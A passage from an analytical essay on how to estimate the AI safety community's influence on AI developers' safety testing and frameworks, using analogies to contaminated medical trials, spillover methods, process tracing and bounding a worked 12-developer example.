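Control groups have changed during medical trials too. The Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial tested whether a programme against smoking, high blood pressure and high cholesterol would prevent deaths from heart disease. It randomly assigned 12,866 American men at high risk to two groups (Stamler, Neaton and colleagues, 2012, *Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial Revisited*). The 6,428 men in the programme got years of counselling, dietary advice and treatment. The 6,438 in the "usual care" group got an annual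 examination and a referral to their ordinary doctors.

The trial's main report, *Multiple risk factor intervention trial. Risk factor changes and mortality results* (1982), covers an average of seven years of follow-up. Heart disease killed 17.9 per 1,000 men in the programme and 19.3 per 1,000 in usual care, a difference of 7.1% that could easily have been chance. Deaths from all causes were slightly higher in the programme. Risk factors had fallen in both groups, though further in the programme.

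The usual-care men had changed their habits a good deal. *Comparison of smoking behavior change for SI and UC study groups* (1991) follows the roughly 8,200 men who smoked at the first screening:

| Share of smokers who reported having quit | After 1 year | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Programme | 43.1% | 48.9% |
| Usual care | 13.5% | 28.8% |
| Gap | 29.6 points | 20.1 points |

Ockene, Hymowitz and colleagues report fourth-year quit rates of 40% in the programme and 21% in usual care. Between the first year and the sixth, the usual-care quit rate more than doubled, and the gap between the groups shrank by a third even though more men in the programme had quit by the end. A shrinking gap between AI developers could similarly mislead an evaluator into thinking that the safety community's influence had weakened.

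Some of this change may have been contamination, since the men knew that researchers considered them at high risk, and a doctor examined them every year. But it might also have happened without the trial, because many other men were presumably hearing the same advice from their own doctors. The trial's researchers needed to know whether their situation was like the 12 developers' 10% history or their 50% one.

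*The effect of "usual care" on cardiovascular risk factors* (1984) checked whether being in the trial had affected the usual-care men by matching 64 of them with men who had looked similar at the first screening but had not entered the trial. After 45 months on average, diastolic blood pressure had fallen by 11 mm Hg in both groups, similar shares of both groups were taking medication for it, and cholesterol had not changed in either. The study concludes that doctors everywhere had become better at treating blood pressure, and that being in the trial had made little further difference.

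On that evidence, the trial resembles the history in which governments would have acted anyway. The programme had little effect on the usual-care group, which was changing for other reasons, so the gap between the groups was a fair measure of what the programme added. But the check was small and didn't cover smoking, where the usual-care group's change was most striking. Some of the fall in blood pressure may also have been regression to the mean, because a man who enters a study on the basis of an unusually high reading will tend to have a lower one next time.

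What counts as background depends on the question, as it does with influence through governments. A historian asking how much research on risk factors had improved Americans' heart health would count better treatment by ordinary doctors as part of the effect.

The evidence doesn't show that a changing control group ruined this trial, as people sometimes claim. The 1982 report lists the usual-care group's improvement as only part of one possible explanation for the result. The explanation it presents as more likely is that giving up smoking and lowering cholesterol helped some men, while the blood pressure drugs may have harmed others. Stamler and colleagues put more weight on the low number of deaths, which left the trial too weak to detect a modest benefit. Deaths were low for several reasons besides the usual-care men's new habits. When they counted heart attacks, heart failure and heart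 surgery as well as deaths, 520 men in the programme had at least one of these events, compared with 602 in usual care, a statistically significant reduction of 14%. This result isn't conclusive either, because they chose the measure long after the trial had ended and the participants had known which group they were in.

The analogy with AI fails where it would be most useful. The researchers could look for men outside the trial because there were millions of them. Someone who wants to know why Meta tests for biological risks would need to find similar companies that had no contact with the AI safety community, and the search for such a company found none.

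### The health checks that went national

*NHS health checks through general practice* (Cochrane, Davey and colleagues, 2012) reports on a study that lost its control group before the researchers could use it. They had spent two years piloting and planning a trial of ways to prevent heart disease and strokes in Stoke-on-Trent, England, which would randomly assign what each medical practice offered its patients. Just after the evaluation began in 2009, the government launched the NHS Health Check, a national programme to find and treat people at high risk. The researchers decided that continuing with their design would be neither ethical nor practical.

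The trial randomised individual patients within practices. All 601 patients got the health check, and 236 of them were also offered a lifestyle coach and free sessions on weight, exercise, cooking and positive thinking. A year later, the average estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease had fallen from 32.9% to 29.4% in patients who got the check alone and from 31.9% to 29.2% in those also offered the extra support.

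Those two changes differ by 0.8 points in favour of the check alone, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. This is useful evidence that the extra support added little, at least in the first year. It can't show what the health check itself did, because both groups received it. The gap would have been the same if the check had cut everybody's risk by 20 points or not at all. The researchers nonetheless credit the health check with the fall in both groups, though they acknowledge that the lack of a control group makes this hard to establish. They had picked these patients because their estimated risk was high, so regression to the mean may explain some of the fall here too.

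An evaluator who started comparing AI developers in 2026 would be in much the same position. California's law and the EU's code now cover companies on both sides of the comparison, so the difference between the two sides mostly measures what ties to the AI safety community add to the effect of those rules.

The Stoke researchers knew far more about their contamination, though, than someone measuring the AI safety community's influence does. They knew when the NHS Health Check had started, what it consisted of, and that every patient in the study had received it. They also didn't have to ask whether their own trial had caused the programme. For AI, the equivalent question is the main one, because a law counts as background, like the NHS Health Check, only if it would have passed without the community.

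### Why chance assignment matters more than the contamination

Both trials had an advantage that no comparison of AI companies can match. When chance divides 12,866 men into two groups, the groups will be almost identical on average in age, habits and stubbornness, whether or not anyone measures these things. B is close to zero, and the researchers have only T and S to disentangle. Even the Stoke trial, with 601 patients, had this advantage in part. (More patients withdrew after chance had assigned them to the extra support than after it had assigned them to the check alone, which is why the groups were so unequal in size and may have differed in other ways as well.)

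Anthropic's founders had ties to the community before the company existed, so those ties were not randomly assigned. Even random assignment would leave large differences between the groups by chance, with only 12 companies. Because B is unknown, many histories of the 12 developers fit besides the two already described. Suppose the strongly tied developers were so cautious that 85% of them would have tested without the community, compared with 10% of the weakly tied ones, which makes B 75 points. The community then raised the testing rate by 5 points among the strongly tied developers and by 40 among the weakly tied ones. The gap is again 5 − 40 + 75 = 40 points, but nearly all of the community's influence was on the companies that the comparison treats as uninfluenced.

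## Estimating influence without an untreated group

An evaluator who can't find an uninfluenced developer needs another way to estimate what developers would have done without the AI safety community. The evaluator might infer this from a company's past behaviour, its other practices, or the documents and people behind a particular decision. Each method relies on an assumption in place of a comparison with an uninfluenced developer, and some of these assumptions are much more plausible than others.

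### Forecasting each developer from its own past

The evaluator could fit a model to each developer's record from before the influence began, use it to predict what the developer would have done without the influence, and subtract that prediction from what the developer did. This doesn't require an untreated developer or a theory of how the influence spread.

Celli and colleagues argue that such forecasts can still work when a policy affects everybody. The forecasts can then estimate the average effect on treated units, the average spillover on the others, and the average over both groups. They can't separate the effect of a treated unit's own treatment from the effect of its neighbours' treatment, because there was no earlier period in which the unit was exposed to only one of them.

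The method needs three assumptions:

- Nobody changed their behaviour in anticipation, before the date on which the policy is supposed to have started.
- Without the policy, the outcome would have kept following the same pattern.
- The record is long and regular enough for accurate forecasts.

Celli and colleagues tested the method on simulated data for 3,109 American counties. In each of 200 runs, they gave an invented policy to 200 counties chosen at random. The policy raised the outcome by 5 in each treated county, and by 1.2 in any county for each treated neighbour, so the true average effect over all counties was 0.77. An evaluator who knew that the policy spilled over only between counties that touch could find unaffected counties for comparison, and estimated the effect almost exactly. On average, an evaluator who guessed that it reached counties whose centres were within 30 km missed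 826 of the 928 untreated counties it had affected, and estimated the effect at about 0.36, less than half its true size.

The forecasts of the average effect didn't depend on such a guess and were close to right on average, even in a second simulation where spillovers reached every county. But they were very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.55, versus 0.02 for the comparison that used the right map. Random shocks to individual counties would nearly cancel out across 3,109 of them, so most of this noise must come from shocks that the simulation applies to all counties at once. A forecast can't separate the effect of such a shock from the effect of the policy.

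The same difficulty arises in their real example. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. An earlier study had found that this cut car theft on protected blocks by about 75% relative to other blocks. Celli and colleagues reanalysed the data both ways. The table gives their estimates of the change in car thefts per block in August, the first full month of protection:

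| Blocks | Number | Compared with blocks more than two away | Compared with a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37 | −0.035 | −0.049 |
| One block away | 161 | −0.085 | −0.035 |
| Two blocks away | 226 | +0.023 | +0.064 |
| More than two blocks away | 452 | Assumed to be 0 | +0.041 |
| All | 876 | −0.011 | +0.029 |

The comparison between blocks suggests that theft fell slightly overall, though the fall could easily be due to chance. The forecast suggests a statistically significant rise, which Celli and colleagues take as a sign that thieves moved to unguarded streets.

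I doubt that thefts displaced from protected and adjacent blocks explain most of the increase further away. Multiplying the forecast estimates by the number of blocks gives about 7 fewer thefts on protected and adjacent blocks, and about 33 more on blocks further away. Even if every prevented theft happened elsewhere in the sample instead, that would explain only 7 of the 33. The rest might have come from other parts of the city, or from moving police off ordinary streets to guard the buildings. Or car theft may have been rising anyway. The forecasts use less than four months of earlier data. A check on the last period before the policy found mostly small errors, but the method would still count any citywide rise in August as an effect of the police.

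Forecasting from past records works much less well for AI developers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all started in 2023, so they have no earlier record to use. Anthropic has had ties to the community since its founding, so its record contains no uninfluenced period. No company had a frontier safety framework before September 2023, so a model fitted to the earlier records would predict that none ever would. An evaluator who relied on that prediction would credit the community with every framework, but only by assuming that no company would have written one without it.

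The release of ChatGPT is the equivalent of the citywide rise in theft. Within a year, governments were hiring AI researchers, companies were racing to release models, and the AI safety community had more access to governments and companies than ever before. An analyst who compared these years with a forecast based on data up to 2022 would attribute the effects of all these changes to the community.

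Forecasts might still help answer a narrower question over a few months. An evaluator could use the tests that developers reported with each new model in 2024 and 2025 to predict what they would report in the first half of 2026, then treat the difference between the predicted and actual reports as a rough estimate of what California's law added. Even this estimate assumes that little else changed in those months, but models became much better at hacking.

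### Comparing degrees of exposure

When every developer has had some exposure, the evaluator can compare those with more exposure to those with less. This requires an exposure mapping, a rule that assigns each unit a level of exposure based on who received the treatment and how the units are connected. In one example from Aronow and colleagues, a person can have the treatment and a treated friend, the treatment alone, a treated friend alone, or neither. For AI developers, the levels, from lowest to highest, might be reading public documents, signing a pledge, and having METR help write the company's policy.

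*Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) explains why choosing the rule, called an exposure mapping, takes judgement. The simplest rule counts only a unit's own treatment, which assumes no interference. The most complicated rule makes every unit's situation unique, leaving nothing to compare. The evaluator has to choose something in between, and *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) points out that important earlier results hold only if that choice is correct. Aronow and colleagues describe an antibullying experiment in New Jersey schools, where researchers asked students whom they had been spending time with. If the programme also affected friends of friends, a mapping that included only friends could give biased results. For AI companies, nobody has even a record of the direct contacts between them.

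In the 12-developer example, the estimated effect depends heavily on the exposure scores. Suppose an evaluator scores exposure out of 10, giving the strongly tied developers 9 and the weakly tied ones 4. The two groups differ by 5 in exposure and by 40 percentage points in testing, or 8 percentage points for each unit of exposure. Extrapolating to zero exposure gives a testing rate of 18% in the no-community world and an average effect of 45 percentage points.

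If the evaluator had given the weakly tied developers a score of 2 instead, the same method would put the rate without the community at 39% and the effect at 25 points. A score of 6 would put the rate at −30%, which is impossible. The data on testing do not show how many units of exposure signing the Seoul commitments should count for.

Selection also remains a problem. In an experiment, researchers can correct for it because they ran the lottery and know each person's chance of ending up at each level, but nobody can make that correction for AI companies.

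A safer use of exposure is to rule out theories of how the influence spread. Bowers, Fredrickson and Panagopoulos (2012), in *Reasoning about Interference Between Units*, recommend stating a theory explicitly, working out what the data would look like if it were true, and checking whether the actual data contradict it. In one of their examples, an experiment with election monitors, thugs who see monitors arrive in one village may go to intimidate voters in an unmonitored village instead. Comparing the two villages then mixes the monitors' effect on one with their effect on the other. A researcher who suspects this can include it in the theory and test it.

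The formal tests need random assignment, but their logic is useful without it. The Seoul pledge wasn't sufficient to produce a framework, since eight of the 20 signatories still didn't have one in December 2025. Nor was it necessary, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic published frameworks before signing. The pledge may still have made frameworks more likely at companies already close to writing one.

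### Using the dates at which channels reached developers

The Seoul pledge, the Frontier Model Forum and the various laws reached different developers at different times. An evaluator can list these dates, look for a change in a developer's practice soon after each one, and compare that developer with others that the same pledge, forum or law hadn't yet reached. This works if the order in which developers were reached had nothing to do with how soon each would have changed anyway, and if no developer changed in anticipation or learned from those reached earlier.

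Dates are most useful for ruling out causes. Meta studied biological risk with Llama 3 before it made the Seoul pledge or joined the Forum, so neither is a likely cause of the study. But *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Meta was one of seven companies that had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. These included testing models for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves. The commitments are a much more plausible cause, so whether the community deserves credit for Meta's study depends on what the community contributed to them.

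When many developers change at once, the timing can also suggest a cause. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 12 companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than half of which announced theirs that year. That timing fits the Seoul pledge's deadline of February 2025.

However, 2025 was also when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger safeguards to new models, because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Other companies may have seen this and decided that they needed a policy. Publication dates should bunch around February if the deadline was the cause, and follow each company's own model releases if growing capabilities were. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had all published by April, which is evidence for the deadline. But the deadline may only have brought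 forward, by a few months, policies that the companies would have published anyway.

Comparing developers by how long ago they made a commitment can be badly misleading, as the White House commitments show. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found public evidence that the first group had done 69.0% of what it had promised on average, compared with 44.6% for the second group and 13.3% for Apple. The first two groups signed only two months apart and both had over 15 months to act, so the extra time can hardly explain the 24-point gap between them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If channels of influence generally reach the best-prepared developers first, this method will overstate their effect.

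### Comparing practices inside the same company

A cautious company with a large legal department will probably do better than others on all kinds of safety practices. To allow for this, the evaluator can measure two practices at the same company, one that the AI safety community promoted and one that it largely ignored, before and after the community's influence. If Meta's score for dangerous capability testing rose by 50 points and its score for the other practice rose by 20, the evaluator would credit the community with the 30-point difference.

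The calculation uses only one company, so it doesn't matter that the community influenced them all. But the evaluator has to assume that both practices would have grown equally without the community, and that the community had no effect on the second practice.

Wang and colleagues' study comes closest to providing the data such an estimate would need. They turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies, using what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, then settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

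They scored only one date, so nobody can use the study to measure change. It can show whether strongly tied developers were ahead on everything or mainly on what the community cared about. Averaging the scores by group gives:

| Commitment | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Other ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, including for severe risks | 89% | 44% | 17% |
| Security of model weights | 56% | 33% | 0% or 10% |
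| Bounties for reporting flaws | 83% | 67% | 10% |
| Watermarking and tracing AI content | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 44% | 56% | 27% |

(The last column has two figures for weight security because Palantir scores nothing on it in the study's text and full marks in its tables.)

The community pushed hard for red-teaming and weight security, and much less for the other three. The strongly tied developers score 44 points higher than Amazon, Meta and Microsoft on red-teaming and 11 points lower on society's greatest challenges. A general difference in how well the companies are run wouldn't produce that pattern. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves 56 points that might come from ties to the community.

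With bounties as the comparison practice, only 28 points are left. Against the other ten companies nothing is left, because the gap in bounties is as wide as the gap in red-teaming. The White House version of bounties covered unsafe behaviour by AI models, which the community cared about, as well as security flaws. Bounties otherwise look like a reasonable comparison, because software companies were paying people to report security flaws long before anyone worried about AI catastrophes. Each percentage for a group of three companies rests on only 6 to 12 answers. An evaluator who chose the comparison practice after seeing this table could get almost any result.

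The question closest to dangerous capability testing is whether a company's red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list, including self-replication. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had public evidence of this.

The watermarking scores are evidence in the other direction. Companies that make neither images nor audio passed automatically, but the other eight still averaged 84%. Six of those eight help run an industry coalition that sets standards for tracing content. Companies can therefore spread a safety practice among themselves without much help from the community, which is some reason to think they would also have tested for severe risks to some extent. This evidence is weak, because deepfakes already embarrass companies, while engineered pandemics are still hypothetical.

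The table still compares companies with each other, so it removes general differences between them but not contamination, since Amazon's red-teaming may also owe something to the community. Comparing one company at two dates would avoid this. Researchers could apply the same 30 questions to what companies had published in 2022, using archived web pages. The main danger would be that the community's influence also affected the comparison practice. If Meta moved staff from bounties to biological testing, bounties would fall and the community's effect would look too large.

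### Tracing how a decision was made

Political scientists often explain a single event through process tracing, which means checking each step in a proposed chain of causes against documents and interviews. *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) describes how they sort evidence by what it can prove. In a hoop test, the evidence must exist if the explanation is true, so its absence rules the explanation out. In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence is enough to confirm the explanation, but failing to find it proves little.

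For the claim that Amazon has capability thresholds because of the AI safety community to be true, the idea must have existed before Amazon adopted it, and someone at Amazon must have had a chance to learn of it. The claim passes both of these hoop tests, but so would nearly any such claim about a company that belonged to the Forum. A smoking gun would be an email in which an Amazon manager proposed thresholds because Google had them. Companies rarely publish such emails, so not finding one is only weak evidence against the claim.

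The evidence on AI companies mostly falls between these two tests. The resemblance between Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" suggests where Amazon got its wording, but a company that had already decided to write a policy might well copy a competitor's to save time. G42's acknowledgement of METR and SaferAI is close to a smoking gun for their influence on the text, but not for their influence on the decision to have a policy. Evaluators should trace that decision separately from the decision about what to put in the policy.

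Participants can say what they would have done without the community's influence, which documents seldom record, but they have reasons to slant their answers. Anthropic's claim to have encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind makes Anthropic look good. The same claim from someone at Google would be stronger evidence, because companies don't usually like to admit following a competitor. Interviewers should ask people why a test began before mentioning the community, and should also talk to those who opposed the test.

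Some researchers weigh such evidence with a Bayes factor, the probability of seeing it if one explanation is true divided by the probability of seeing it if a rival is true. The hard part is choosing these probabilities. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes stating every assumption in a model, then varying assumptions such as the extra weight given to a smoking gun, one at a time, to see whether the conclusion changes.

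Suppose an evaluator thinks Amazon had a 60% chance of using a phrase so similar to Google's if its staff copied from Google's policy, and a 5% chance if they had never seen the policy. The Bayes factor is 12, which turns even odds into a 92% probability of copying. But perhaps both companies got the phrase from discussions at the Forum. If the chance of the resemblance is 30% under that explanation, the factor falls to 2 and the probability, again from even odds, to 67%. Much of the evidence's strength in the first calculation came from comparing copying with an explanation that made the resemblance unlikely.

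### Borrowing and independent invention

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs across many societies. Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have copied a custom from one another or inherited it from a common ancestor, an objection that became known as Galton's problem. If ten societies all learned a custom from an eleventh, they provide roughly one piece of evidence about why societies adopt it.

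Agreement among a dozen AI companies that they need capability thresholds is poor evidence that any sensible company would have reached the same conclusion without the community. Most of these companies had read the earlier frameworks and had promised governments to write their own, so treating their conclusions as independent is the mistake Galton warned about.

Anthropologists later dealt with the problem by choosing societies that were unlikely to have influenced each other. George Murdock and Douglas White sorted more than 1,200 societies into about 200 groups of close relatives and drew a sample of 186 from these groups. Doing the same with frontier safety frameworks would leave a very small sample, because nearly all of them seem to descend at least partly from what ARC Evals proposed in 2023.

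An evaluator of the community's influence can also make the opposite mistake of counting an independent invention as borrowing. Bengio and colleagues list tests, capability thresholds, security measures and planned responses as common parts of frameworks. An engineer asked to write a safety policy for a dangerous product might come up with most of these unaided, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of copying. Shared features with no practical function are better evidence, such as an odd name, an unusual order of topics or a repeated error. Two companies may need thresholds for the same reason, but that reason doesn't explain why both would call them "critical".

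It is hard to tell whether the AI safety community influenced the decision by China's internet regulator to warn about self-replication. The regulator's staff may have read ARC Evals' work on the subject, or work based on it. Or they may have thought of it themselves, since the idea of machines that copy themselves is older than the AI safety community. To settle the question, someone would need to find out what the drafters had read.

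### Putting bounds on the answer

None of these methods will produce one reliable estimate, but together they can narrow the range of possible effects. In the 12-developer example, the community's average effect is 63.3% minus the baseline, which is the average chance that a developer would test if the community didn't exist. With no evidence, the baseline could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the effect could be anywhere from −36.7 to 63.3 percentage points. If the community never made a developer less likely to test, the baseline can't be above 63.3% and the effect can't be below zero.

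The two main histories of those developers had baselines of 10% and 50%. If these are the lowest and highest baselines that anyone finds believable, the effect is between 13.3 and 53.3 percentage points.

Findings about individual developers can narrow that range. Suppose internal documents show that two of the 12 had planned their tests before any contact with the community and would have run them without it. The baseline is then at least 2/12, or 16.7%, so the effect is at most 46.7 points. Suppose three others now test only because a community adviser or a pledge changed the minds of managers who had refused. If the community didn't discourage any other developer from testing, the effect is at least 3/12, or 25 points. These five findings cut the range's width from 40 points to about 22. If one of the last three is wrong, the minimum falls to 16.7 points.

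For real developers, the following evidence would help most:

| Evidence | How it would change the range |
|---|---|
| Government papers showing that British or American security agencies planned to ask for these tests before community members advised them | Lowers the maximum, for many developers at once |
| Officials' accounts of governments rejecting such tests until community members made the case | Raises the minimum, for many developers at once |
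| A weakly tied developer's own plan for tests, dated before any contact with the community | Lowers the maximum by one developer |
| Records of a developer refusing to test until an adviser or pledge persuaded it | Raises the minimum by one developer |
| Proof that DeepSeek tested in private, and why it started | Either, depending on the reason |

Evidence about governments is the most useful because a government can influence every developer in its market. It is also probably easier to get, because retired officials give interviews and freedom of information laws cover many government papers but not company emails.

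### Which methods to use first

I would start with dates, which are easy to collect and can rule out some explanations in an afternoon. I would then use process tracing, first on the government decisions behind the Seoul commitments and then on a few developers with weak ties to the AI safety community. Process tracing takes longer than any statistical method here, but it is the only method that directly examines why somebody made a decision.

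Meanwhile, someone who hasn't seen the results should choose the comparison practices, and someone else should score them at two dates. The evaluator should trust the interviews less if testing grew no faster than the comparison practices at companies where interviewees gave the community most of the credit. The evaluator then uses the findings to calculate the bounds.

Exposure scores are best used last, to check whether the range looks plausible under several scorings. I would use forecasts only for short-term questions about a single law or pledge, not to estimate the community's total influence.

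### A template for reporting a result

Besides naming the two worlds it compares, an estimate should state what evidence set each end of its range. The entries below use the invented findings about the 12 developers:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Practice | Testing new models for help with biological weapons, whether or not the company publishes the results |
| Developers and date | 12 named developers, June 2026 |
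| Practice in the actual world | 63.3% chance of testing on average |
| No-community world | The community never formed, and its members became ordinary machine learning researchers |
| Governments in that world | Do whatever they would have done without the community |
| Channels included | All of them, including pledges and laws |
| Evidence for the maximum | Two developers had their own plans to test |
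| Evidence for the minimum | Three developers refused to test until the community's influence reached them |
| Effect | 25 to 46.7 percentage points, or 3 to 5.6 more developers testing |
| Main assumption | The community led no developer to test less |
| Not known | Whether security agencies would have asked for the same tests, and when |

The evaluator would write that in June 2026, on average, between 3 and 5.6 more of the 12 developers were testing for biological risks than would have been if the AI safety community had never formed, assuming that the community did not deter any developer from testing.
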